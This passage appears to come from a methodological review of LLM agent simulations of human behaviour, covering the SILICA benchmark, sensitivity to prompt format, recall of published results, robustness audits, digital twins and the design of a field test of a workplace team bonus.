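where p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of other people. If p is 0.01, q is 0.15 and 20 percent of people already have the product, another 3.2 percent adopt it that year. A researcher can change q and see exactly what word of mouth contributes.

With LLM agents, the researcher must first decide how a conversation lasting minutes can represent a year of contact. If the agents chat freely, they may never reach a decision, so the researcher limits the length, steers them towards the product and decides what they remember. Each intervention makes the conversation less natural, and the remaining dialogue still makes it hard to see what caused the result. Zeng and colleagues worry that such agents end up too complicated to explain anything and too artificial to be realistic. Their argument is a thought experiment, so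 it does not show that every simulation has this problem. But if colleagues in a simulated office talk once a week and a new habit spreads within a year, it is unclear how much of that speed comes from the schedule.

### The case for simulating people anyway

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Their best evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the experimental effects scored 91 percent on a measure of correlation adjusted for measurement error, compared with 84 percent for laypeople's predictions. Where experts had also made forecasts, they did about as well as GPT-4.

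This is good evidence that a model can predict how people respond to a situation on average. It is weak evidence about groups, because the participants answered surveys separately. The model also forecast the results as an outside observer rather than playing the participants. Anthis and colleagues recommend forecasting in general, since a model trained to please its users may be better at predicting an uncooperative person than at playing one.

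They acknowledge that agents vary too little, misrepresent some groups, try too hard to please and may fail in unfamiliar situations. In the money-request game, for example, language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while the median human request was 17. They use the term "alienness" for another problem, human-like results that come from nonhuman mechanisms. They consider all of these problems tractable and suggest richer descriptions of individuals, additional training on human behaviour and, in some cases, base models.

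Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models solve the old problem of validating simulations, and think the models may make it worse. Much of the disagreement about this is over whether progress in AI will make agents more human-like. Results from Binz and colleagues suggest that more capable assistants alone may not be enough to do this, but that training on human behaviour could help.

The two sides are closer on how simulations should be used today. Anthis and colleagues recommend them for pilot studies and exploration, and Larooij and Törnberg think they are most useful in the early stages of developing a theory. Even these uses can fail if models often produce effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases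 where people had shown none. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

Suppose a manager has 20 ideas for improving cooperation, two of which would work, and uses a model with both of those rates to screen them. The model would approve about 17 ideas, including one or two that work, so the manager would learn almost nothing. Ranking the ideas by predicted effect and testing the top few on people might work better, because a model that exaggerates every effect can still put the ideas in the right order. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers publish such rankings alongside the eventual human results, so that others can see how much to trust the rankings.

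## Sensitivity to wording and recall of published experiments

Agents in a simulated team may help each other more after a bonus for reasons that have little to do with the bonus. The effect may depend on wording and disappear if the researcher describes the agents in lists instead of paragraphs. Or the model's training data may include studies in which team bonuses increased cooperation, and the agents may be reproducing that result. A simulation with either fault can still produce averages similar to those of human teams, so researchers test for these faults by deliberately changing the simulation and checking whether the agents respond as they should.

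### Form and content

Some prompt changes present the same information differently. A researcher might turn a paragraph about Raj into a table, or list "help Ines" after "do your own work" instead of before it. Neither change adds or removes information, so Raj's behaviour should stay roughly the same.

Other changes alter the content, such as adding that Raj is ambitious or describing a refusal to help as exploiting a colleague. People also respond to such changes, as they did to the names "Teamwork Game" and "Taxation Game". A shift in the agents' responses after a content change is therefore a fault only if it is much larger or smaller than the shift in people's responses.

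The two are not always easy to distinguish. For example, rewriting a paragraph as a list can make a trait more prominent by giving it its own line.

### SILICA

Bin Tareaf released SILICA in August 2026 to test simulated societies for both faults, and for their resemblance to people. It covers twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 9,115 simulation runs on a single consumer graphics card. The agents play five kinds of game:

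- a ten-round prisoner's dilemma
- a ten-round public goods game for four players, with and without punishment
- one-round bargaining games, including the dictator game
- the money-request game
- a naming game, in which 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten

Bin Tareaf judged most of the averages with equivalence tests and posted the margins publicly about three hours before the first run. The margins were 10 percentage points for public goods contributions and 5 points for bargaining offers and gifts. For the prisoner's dilemma, a model's average only had to fall within the range of averages found in human studies.

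| Outcome | Human benchmark | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, first round | 50% of endowment | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, last round | 15% of endowment | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
| Gift in the dictator game | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |

The agents' initial contributions to the public good were often similar to people's, but their later contributions diverged. Over the ten rounds, contributions rose in seven of the eleven models and ended where they began in three. Only Qwen3-32B's agents gave less over time, and they started at 15 percent of their endowment, far below where people start.

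A simple program that cooperates conditionally did much better, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 percent. It had an advantage because its rule comes from experiments on people. Still, one rule of the kind that older agent-based models used was enough to produce the human decline, and ten of the eleven language models did not behave as if they followed that rule.

The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Teo's agents also contributed less when they could punish. In Bin Tareaf's runs, contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two models that never punished. This suggests that being punished makes agents contribute less, although falling contributions could also have provoked more punishment.

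### What changed the agents' behaviour

Bin Tareaf then changed one feature of the games at a time. Behaviour shifted significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons (11 percent) when the change was a re-rendering, and in 56 of 111 (50 percent) when it was another kind of change.

Some of the eight shifts were very large. When the program listed the two actions in the opposite order, with the same words and payoffs, cooperation fell by 58 points among Qwen3-14B agents, from 85 percent to about 27 percent, and by 40 points among Llama 3.1 agents. Phi-3 agents agreed on names in 90 percent of runs when they received their persona as a sentence, and in none when they received it as a table.

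The remaining 63 comparisons do not prove stability. Most used ten runs with the changed version, which is too few to detect a modest shift, and correcting for multiple comparisons made small shifts even harder to detect.

Bin Tareaf considers most of the sensitivity defensible because the agents are responding to content. That defense is fair for a self-interested persona, which eliminated cooperation in two models. But the 111 comparisons also include technical settings, such as temperature and memory length, which contain no information about an agent's motives or the payoffs. One of these settings, an instruction to reason step by step, cut cooperation among Qwen3-8B agents by 99 points.

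Failures can be as sensitive to wording as successes. Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on a name in the standard game, but always did when given a self-interested persona. A researcher who had tried only the standard version might have concluded that these agents cannot form conventions.

### Does recognising a game mean recalling the result?

The dispute over recall began with an earlier naming-game experiment, in which populations of LLM agents settled on shared names without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might only be reproducing descriptions of such games from the model's training data. They gave the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models gave answers that identified a coordination game and included the strategy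 of repeating a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that the group would settle on one option.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model can recognise its structure under unfamiliar labels. They also point out that people have a similar problem, since economics students, who have studied such games, are more likely to reach the outcomes that theory predicts.

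Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, answer the objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that a model can recognise a game without using that knowledge to play it. When they questioned the models themselves, every answer described a game with a single partner. In a population, agents that stuck with the first name that worked with a partner would prevent wider agreement, because different pairs would settle on different names. The agents also abandoned an established name when a small minority kept using another, whereas an agent that had memorised "keep doing what works" should have resisted.

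This is good evidence against a fixed script, but it doesn't rule out a subtler kind of recall, because a model's training data may also include accounts of minorities overturning conventions. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall could spoil experiments with the ultimatum game. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses attributed their choices to published research.

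A model's ability to recognise a game seems to be a poor predictor of how it plays. Bin Tareaf asked the SILICA models to identify the games and found that their answers predicted none of the behaviour. A better test of recall is to change a familiar game so that the published result is no longer the right answer.

### When rejection pays 40

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the other player rejects it, both normally get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total.

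Bin Tareaf changed one rule so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. The best choice was then to reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. Recall and calculation both lead to rejecting an offer of 20, since people reject such offers even without the 40 points. But a responder following the usual human pattern would accept offers of 33 and 37, while one who had worked out the payoffs would reject them and collect 40.

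At first the test hardly worked, because the same model played both sides and most models never made an offer in the range that would have been informative. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, and recorded where each switched from rejecting to accepting.

| What happened to the model's threshold when rejection paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| It moved to the right place | 1 |
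| It moved part of the way | 2 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| There was no clear threshold | 3 |
| A threshold appeared, but near the usual human one | 1 |

Only R1-Distill succeeded, and it was the only model in the group with special training in reasoning. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B showed the strongest sign of recall. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the new version it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40, which looks more like a failure to respond to the game than recall.

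This test checks whether an agent takes account of the incentives, which is a minimum requirement for simulating a new bonus. An agent can pass without behaving like a person. Nobody has compared these thresholds with those of people playing under the new rule, and a person might turn down 45 points out of 100 as unfair even when rejecting the offer yields only 40. R1-Distill was no closer to human cooperation rates than similar models.

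Another altered game tested for the last-round defection that is common among people in the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best in every round. Qwen3-32B agents always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected 32 percent of the time in the tenth. Defecting gained them nothing, so they were probably imitating the usual human pattern.

### The shuffled names

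In the naming game, six models reached agreement after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the program could detect it. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records for five of them, and in these the agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first twenty meetings. Bin Tareaf at first wrongly concluded that the agents were retrieving a known answer without negotiating.

But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. The program also replaced any unreadable answer with the first name on the list. Agents could therefore match by picking the first name, even if the model had learned nothing about naming games.

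Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The same five models still reached agreement, but without a common order the agents had to do some negotiating, which took between 75 and 129 meetings. They settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for the top of the list. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times longer than before and failed to agree in one of three runs.

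A simulated office could easily have the same problem. If one model plays all the employees, they may agree on a plan because they share its preferences, and a manager could mistake their agreement for good teamwork. The original records did not show the problem, and Bin Tareaf found it only by reading transcripts and considering other explanations for the result.

### How far the results go

SILICA sorts claims into three grades. An *exploratory* claim holds in the standard version of a game for at least one model. A *robust* claim must also keep its direction in at least 80 percent of the changed versions, in three or more model families, and must not reverse when the payoffs change. A *transferable* claim must also pass the equivalence test against people, and the transcripts must fit what researchers know about why people behave that way.

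In SILICA, no result was transferable, and only the formation of conventions was robust. Agents formed a convention by choosing a common name, which is coordination rather than cooperation. Every finding about cooperation, punishment and bargaining remained exploratory.

Even the "robust" grade is questionable. The altered naming game rewards agents for choosing different names, so agents that respond to payoffs should stop agreeing. A convention that survives this change could reflect habit. Bin Tareaf also left the grading scheme out of the plan posted before the runs.

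The models have roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was close to the leading systems of 2026. R1-Distill completed only part of the programme, so the evidence linking reasoning to correct thresholds comes from one small model. The human benchmarks come mostly from university participants in Western countries. Bin Tareaf worked alone, and no independent analyst has checked the code, although the code and transcripts are public.

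### Stronger models

Larger commercial models can be just as sensitive to form. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in October 2026, when newer systems had already overtaken them. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, was written as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, with almost the same words in each. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

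GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0 percent with the list. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when a list or table replaced the paragraph.

| Model | List | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 |

A builder who tested only DeepSeek, or only the table with GPT-5.2, could have concluded that format hardly matters. Other format changes had smaller effects. Changing how the history of play was presented shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points.

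The agents knew that their partner was another model with a similar prompt, which is not how employees see their colleagues. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often employees would cooperate, but they show how much a researcher's conclusion could depend on a decision that most papers would not mention.

Testing agents one at a time can also understate the effect of wording. Replacing the paragraph with the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against four simple programmed partners, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. One likely reason is that each agent's defection prompted the other to defect.

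The table had the opposite pattern, changing GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points against the programmed partners but by only 1 point when two copies played each other. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had found part of the explanation in May, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Against a partner that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the paragraph, which is the full difference between always defecting (5 points) and always cooperating (3 points). A simulated office of such agents could therefore look cooperative until someone added an employee who always cooperates.

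The format of a profile can also change whom agents interact with. In the October study, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social media users and rewrote their profiles from lists into prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7 percent of the time, but directed it at the same person only 55 percent of the time. In a simulated workforce, reformatting profiles could change which colleagues receive help without changing the total hours of help.

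### The call for robustness audits

In their May paper, Ye and colleagues argue that a claim based on a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind it. If researchers only want ideas for further study, they should at least show that a result does not depend on one prompt, one model or one random run. To explain why a group behaves as it does, they should also vary things like memory, the rules of interaction and the environment. Policy advice needs the strictest checks, and this includes using a simulation to choose a firm's bonus scheme.

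Ye and colleagues agree with the objection that all research, including research on people, is sensitive to its methods, but point out that other fields have developed standard ways to check for this. They also separate changes that matter in real life from changes that should not. For example, if cooperation depends on how a manager describes a task, the researcher should limit the claim to that description, whereas a result that depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points casts doubt on the claim itself.

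An audit without human data answers only part of the objection, because it can show that agents respond to a description but not whether they respond too much. It took a comparison with a human experiment to show that Sreedhar and colleagues' agents overreacted to the game's name.

Others object that agents are not human, so even a stable result is only a hypothesis about people. Ye and colleagues accept that such a result is weaker than evidence from people, but note that researchers already use simulations to study policy. The objection is still relevant because a simulation can produce the same wrong result every time. Agents that give half their endowment in every round, whatever the wording, would pass any test of stability but fail to reproduce the decline in people's contributions over successive rounds.

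Cost is the most practical concern. Suppose a builder makes six changes, one at a time, and runs the original and each changed version 30 times on three models, with and without a bonus. That takes 1,260 runs, or about $6,300 at the $5 a run that Larooij and Törnberg estimated for 100 agents in 2025. Testing one change at a time can miss two changes that are harmless separately but not together, but testing every combination of the six would take 11,520 runs and cost about $57,600. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the changes most likely to affect the claim and listing what was left untested.

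An audit may need repeating. In May, GPT-5.2 agents in the social media simulation formed tighter like-minded groups when they saw more posts, but making more agents active in each round had no clear effect. Ye and colleagues found the reverse in October. The statistical methods differed, which may explain part of the change.

### An audit for a workplace simulation

The following audit combines the tests above, using the example of a simulation builder who wants to claim that a bonus for team output makes payroll staff help one another more.

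1. **State the claim and the tolerance.** Before running anything, the builder decides how large the effect must be. Here the bonus is worth paying only if it adds at least 2 hours of help per person each month.
2. **Re-render the prompts.** The builder writes the personas as paragraphs, lists and tables, swaps the order of the possible actions and presents the history in different ways. Each version runs with and without the bonus, because the claim is about the difference between them.
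3. **Change the content separately.** The builder might describe the work as a chore in one version and an opportunity in another. If the effect appears in only one of them, the claim should cover only that one. Data from real staff would show whether they are equally sensitive.
4. **Make the familiar answer wrong.** In the ordinary version, an hour of Raj's help saves Ines two hours. In the altered version it saves her ten minutes, so helping reduces the team's output and its bonus. Agents that understand the incentives should now help less when there is a bonus. A more ambitious test uses an entirely new game, and *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* recommends searching large public collections of training text beforehand to confirm that it does not appear there. Such a search cannot cover a company's private training data.
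5. **Look for accidental agreement.** Each agent should see lists in its own random order. The builder should also count unreadable answers and check what the program does with them. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, for example, an answer that remained unreadable after a second attempt counted as defection.
6. **Repeat the whole simulation with several model families.** Testing single agents is not enough, since interaction can enlarge or hide a difference.

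The results for one model might look like this invented example, in hours of help per person each month.

| Version | No bonus | Bonus | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Personas written as lists | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Order of actions swapped | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Help wastes the team's time | 5 | 8 | +3 |

Writing the personas as lists halves the amount of help agents give without a bonus but leaves the effect of the bonus unchanged, so the claim passes that test. Swapping the actions reduces the effect to 1 hour, below the builder's limit. Under the scheme Ye and colleagues propose, the verdict would be "implementation-sensitive" rather than "robust", "scope-limited" or "inconclusive". The result in the last row is a bigger problem for the builder. The agents help more when offered a bonus that their help reduces, so they are probably reacting to the words "team bonus" rather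 than to what the bonus pays for.

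## From laboratory games to predictions about a real workplace

A simulation could pass that whole audit and still mislead the payroll manager. No test inside the simulation can establish the last of the six premises, that what the agents do carries over to real work. The manager may want to forecast:

- how much a team bonus will raise helping across the whole staff
- whether Raj in particular will help more
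- how each employee's helping and trust will change in the weeks after the bonus starts

A forecaster can be good at one of these predictions and bad at the others. Someone who has read many studies of bonuses may know their usual effect without knowing that Raj dislikes them, or that this team's enthusiasm will fade by the third month.

### Average results of experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, gave GPT-4 the materials from 154 experiments in psychology and management. In the original experiments, people read a short scenario and answered questions about it. GPT-4 played an imaginary participant and answered the same questions.

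A main effect is the effect of one factor on its own, such as a team bonus making people more willing to help. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when the bonus works only on employees who trust their manager. The table covers effects that were statistically significant and had a clear direction in the original experiments. An effect counts as reproduced if GPT-4's answers also showed a significant effect in the same direction.

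| Topic of the experiment | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 185 of 239 (77%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |
| Management | 132 of 178 (74%) | 14 of 45 (31%) |
| Both | 317 of 417 (76%) | 39 of 83 (47%) |

The low figure for interactions in management matters to employers because few policies affect all employees alike. But it comes from only 45 effects, 19 of them from a single journal.

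GPT-4's effects were also 1.43 times as large as the human ones on average, and it produced significant effects in 71.6 percent of the cases where people showed none. A later version of the study covers 156 experiments and is the source of the 81 and 83 percent figures that Hullman and colleagues cite. They put the correlation between its simulated and human effect sizes at roughly 0.5.

All these scores measure agreement with published results, which are often unreliable. In a large replication project, only about half of social science findings held up (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*). The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats. GPT-4 may therefore have exaggerated effects that were already too large.

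Cui and colleagues excluded experiments that required team cooperation or group interaction, studies that followed people over time, and observations of physical behaviour. This is reasonable for a test of GPT-4 as a survey participant, but a simulation of a workforce has to cover most of what they excluded.

### Ranking policies and estimating their size

A 2026 *Nature* paper led by Ashwini Ashokkumar covers the 70 survey experiments that Anthis and colleagues offered as their best evidence. The experiments involved 119,330 Americans and 469 effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects. The final paper reports that the correlation remained high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training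 data ended, so recall cannot be the main explanation.

The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three policies add 1, 2 and 3 hours of help and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true value.

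GPT-4 exaggerated effects by a factor of about 1.4 in the experiments that Cui and colleagues chose and about 2 in Ashokkumar's. Because the factor varies, halving every prediction would not reliably correct it, and a manager would not know which correction to apply to a new bonus.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, experiments that compare many interventions at once, which is closer to the choice a manager faces. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results than they had for the surveys, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone. A company could do this cheaply by asking its own managers for forecasts.

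Results from business experiments are similarly mixed. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine results and the smallest only three. Nearly every model failed to reproduce at least one result, most often that of an experiment on how waiting time affects what customers buy.

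Predicting how a group's answers divide is harder than predicting the direction of an effect. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could estimate the share of a group that would choose each answer to questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, and 100 is a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, improved predictions where most people agreed and made them worse where people were divided. Employees could easily be divided over whether to give up an afternoon for a struggling colleague, so instruction tuning may make predictions of that choice worse.

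### A comparison with human teams

*Simulating Team Psychological Safety with Large Language Models*, a preprint from March 2026, compared 5,280 teams of agents with 247 teams of people in the same work scenarios. In each scenario, the leader either welcomed contributions or did not, and the organisation treated mistakes either as chances to learn or as grounds for blame.

Both factors changed psychological safety in the same direction among agents and people. The effect of an inclusive leader was 2.21 standard deviations for agents and 1.58 for people, and the effect of a learning culture was 1.39 for agents and 0.97 for people. The preprint recommends multiplying simulated main effects by about 0.70 to predict human ones.

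This is weak evidence that a simulation can forecast psychological safety in a real office, partly because the human effects are so large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.58 means that 94 percent of teams with an inclusive leader scored above the average team without one. Effects this large are rare in social science, and they are easier to explain if the scenarios made the expected answer fairly obvious by describing a leader who welcomes questions and then asking whether people would feel safe asking one.

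The 0.70 correction also comes from the same human teams it is meant to predict. Multiplying 2.21 and 1.39 by 0.70 gives 1.55 and 0.97, which match those teams' results very closely, but nobody has tested the correction on new teams.

Two details cast doubt on the statistics. The agents passed all eight tests meant to expose false effects, but only "after theoretical refinement", which suggests that the researchers revised some predictions after seeing results. The preprint also reports no significant difference (p = .182) between agents and people in how much of the effect worked through an intermediate step. That share was 77.7 percent for agents (95 percent interval 73.2 to 82.2) and 90.7 percent for people (83.8 to 97.6). If the two groups are independent, these intervals imply a p-value of about .002.

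### Predicting a particular person

A digital twin is an LLM agent built to imitate one real person. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from Americans' answers to 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other matters. They then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people, and compared their answers on 164 outcomes. *Science Advances* later published the study, which had 1,784 participants according to its press release, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Gupta (2026) covered the study for *Science News* in September 2026, in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

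Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the answer scale. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people on each outcome, which shows whether people who scored high had twins that scored high. The figures for less detailed twins come from a Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026).

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
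|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | – |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | – |

On a scale from 1 to 7, an accuracy of 0.748 means an average error of about 1.5 points. Adding nearly five hundred more answers reduced that error by about a hundredth of a point.

Accuracy can be high even when a model can't tell people apart. Suppose Maya, Tom and Raj rate their willingness to help at 3, 4 and 5 out of 7. A model that predicts 4 for all three has an accuracy of 0.89, but it doesn't identify Raj as the most willing. Correlation is the better measure for predicting individuals, and the detailed answers did improve it. But a correlation of 0.197 is still low, and Olivier Toubia, one of the researchers, compared it to the link between height and intelligence.

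The extra detail did not improve estimates of the group average, which were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would be roughly as accurate. A manager who wants to know the staff's average opinion of a bonus could therefore do about as well by asking ten randomly chosen employees, provided they answer frankly.

The twins did have an advantage on questions that nobody had yet answered. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data, and it needed about 180 people's answers to each new question to match the twins' correlation. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so part of the difficulty may be that personality and past answers can only partly predict a new judgement. A company with no data on a new policy might therefore learn something from twins,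 though a large one that has already run a pilot may not need them.

Some of the twins' errors would matter in a study of cooperation. Their correlations with people were higher on topics such as altruism and conflict, but lower when one answer was socially desirable. Offering to help a colleague is both altruistic and socially desirable, so it is unclear how well twins would predict it. Twins' answers also showed more trust in others and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than people's answers did. Twins more closely matched people with more education and higher incomes, so a simulated company might represent its managers more accurately than its warehouse staff.

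Simulations can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated survey responses overstated demographic differences and made some opinions look almost universal. An employer relying on such a simulation could wrongly conclude that older and younger staff need different bonus schemes, and could overlook disagreement within each group.

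### Change from day to day

Forecasting the effects of a new policy depends on within-person change, meaning how an employee's state varies around that employee's own average. Comparing employees with one another cannot show this. People who work long hours may be more engaged than their colleagues because they like the job, yet each may be less engaged on their own longest days. A manager who saw only the comparison between people might lengthen everyone's hours and reduce engagement.

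In October 2026, Vaid and Whillans published the most direct test of whether language models can reproduce such changes in employees. They used the 300 invented employees described earlier, and the procedure had four steps:

1. A program calculated each employee's usual engagement, psychological safety, creativity and team trust from their personality.
2. It drew the circumstances of six workdays for each employee.
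3. A language model wrote a portrait of each employee and an account of each day.
4. Every model under test read the same portraits and accounts, took the employee's part and rated the four states as they stood at 5:30 pm.

Vaid and Whillans tested 36 models from nine developers and analysed the 34 that produced complete results, each covering 1,800 employee-days. They compared the models' ratings with norms and effects from research on people.

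| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Direction of links between personality and average state | Right in 84.3% of cases |
| Direction of links between a day's circumstances and that day's state | Right in 72.6% of cases |
| Strength of those daily links, as a correlation | About 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published research |
| Split between lasting differences among employees and daily changes | 26 of 34 models matched |
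| Share of ratings at the ends of the scale | All 34 models matched |

They also used equivalence tests for six statistical properties, including the last two in the table, and no model passed more than three. Few models matched the distribution of people's ratings or the way the four states vary together. But some of the human targets for how the states vary together were provisional, and six days is too short to measure reliably how one day's state carries over into the next.

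The weak daily links are the most important result for anyone testing a policy. Suppose an employee's trust in the team typically varies by 0.4 points from day to day, and their workload one day is one standard deviation above their normal level. Trust would be 0.16 points lower that day if the correlation were −0.40, but only 0.02 points lower if it were −0.05. A manager using the simulation could conclude that a heavier workload would barely harm trust.

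Larger models did no better than mid-sized ones. The day-to-day variation in ratings differed from the human norm by about 4 percent for Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model, and about 6 percent for GPT-5.5. The smaller Gemma 3 4B was off by about 53 percent, although it got the direction of every personality link right.

### How much of the result was built in

The 84 percent figure is much less impressive than it looks, because Vaid and Whillans created the employees using published links between personality and average state. The prompt also gave each model the employee's usual level and typical range, so a model could reproduce these links by repeating the numbers it was given.

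The same information makes it easier to match the split between lasting differences and daily changes. A program with no language model could report each employee's usual level plus a random daily change of the right size. It should do well on both tests without using any knowledge of human psychology. Including such a program in the benchmark would show how much the language models add.

The daily links are a fairer test, because the prompts did not include the day's correct ratings. The models got the direction right in almost three-quarters of cases, which is modest evidence that they have learned what makes a workday good or bad. When Vaid and Whillans removed the usual level from the prompt, agreement on direction rose from 71 to 77 percent in one set of checks, but the correlations remained just as weak.

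They trace the weakness to several causes. A model tends to report an average reaction instead of one employee's reaction on one day, and post-training discourages extreme answers. Information about the day's circumstances can also be lost when they are written up as an account, and again when the account is turned into a rating. This last explanation deserves more attention because all the models read the same accounts. If the accounts barely reflected the circumstances, every model would show weak links, as they all did. Asking people to rate the same accounts would show whether the accounts or the models were at fault.

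Vaid and Whillans also argue that these four states change little from day to day, since about three-quarters of the variation in them is between people. This can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation measures how consistently two things move together, however small the movements are, so small changes in trust could still follow workload closely. Correlations were stronger for exhaustion, fatigue and flow (complete absorption in a task), which vary more from day to day, but still reached only 0.06 to 0.08.

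The agents also did not interact with each other. They rated accounts of workdays that another model had written in advance, and their "team trust" ratings concerned colleagues who existed only in those accounts. No agent could break a promise to another on Tuesday and get less help from it on Wednesday. The benchmark tests one part of a simulated workforce, and adding interaction could make the daily links stronger or introduce new errors.

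Language models therefore seem to exaggerate the effects of experimental conditions, where the prompt often makes one difference stand out, and to understate the effects of ordinary events in a long account of someone's day. A manager who applied the preprint's 0.70 correction to simulated daily trust would shrink an estimate that was already too small.

### A test in a real firm

A decisive test would require researchers to forecast the result of a real policy change before it happens. Suppose a company with 60 teams plans to introduce a team bonus. It draws lots to choose 30 teams to start in January, and the other 30 start in April. Until April, the later teams show what would have happened without the bonus. The company records the hours employees spend helping colleagues and asks employees about trust each week, with consent safeguards like those that Vaid and Whillans propose.

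In December, the researchers fix the model version, prompts and code, then run the simulation. They register its predictions for the average effect, the change for each employee and the week-by-week path, along with the scoring rules. Managers should not see the forecasts until the test is over, because they might treat a team differently if they expect it to do badly. The outcome can't be in the model's training data because it hasn't happened yet.

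The researchers also need simple forecasts for comparison. In this invented example, the bonus really adds 1.5 hours of help per person each month.

| Forecast | Predicted gain | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average of earlier bonus studies | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The company's managers | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Agents following a fixed rule of conditional cooperation | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Simulated workforce | 4.0 | 2.5 |
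| Simulated workforce, halved | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The simulated workforce correctly predicts the direction of change, but its forecast is less accurate than predicting no change. Halving the forecast makes it as accurate as the two simplest serious alternatives, but the researchers could count the halved forecast only if they had registered the halving in December.

Even data from 60 teams would not show which of the good forecasts is best. If changes in helping vary between teams with a standard deviation of 3 hours, the 90 percent interval around the measured gain runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 hours. That rules out a gain of 4 hours but not one of 1, 2 or 2.5.

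Forecasts for individuals and for change over time need their own baselines. The simulation's forecasts for individuals should be more accurate than assuming that everyone's helping rises by the same average amount, and its forecasts of change over time should be more accurate than assuming that the increase appears at once and stays constant. Correctly predicting which employees will lose interest by March would be much stronger evidence for the simulation than predicting that a bonus raises helping.

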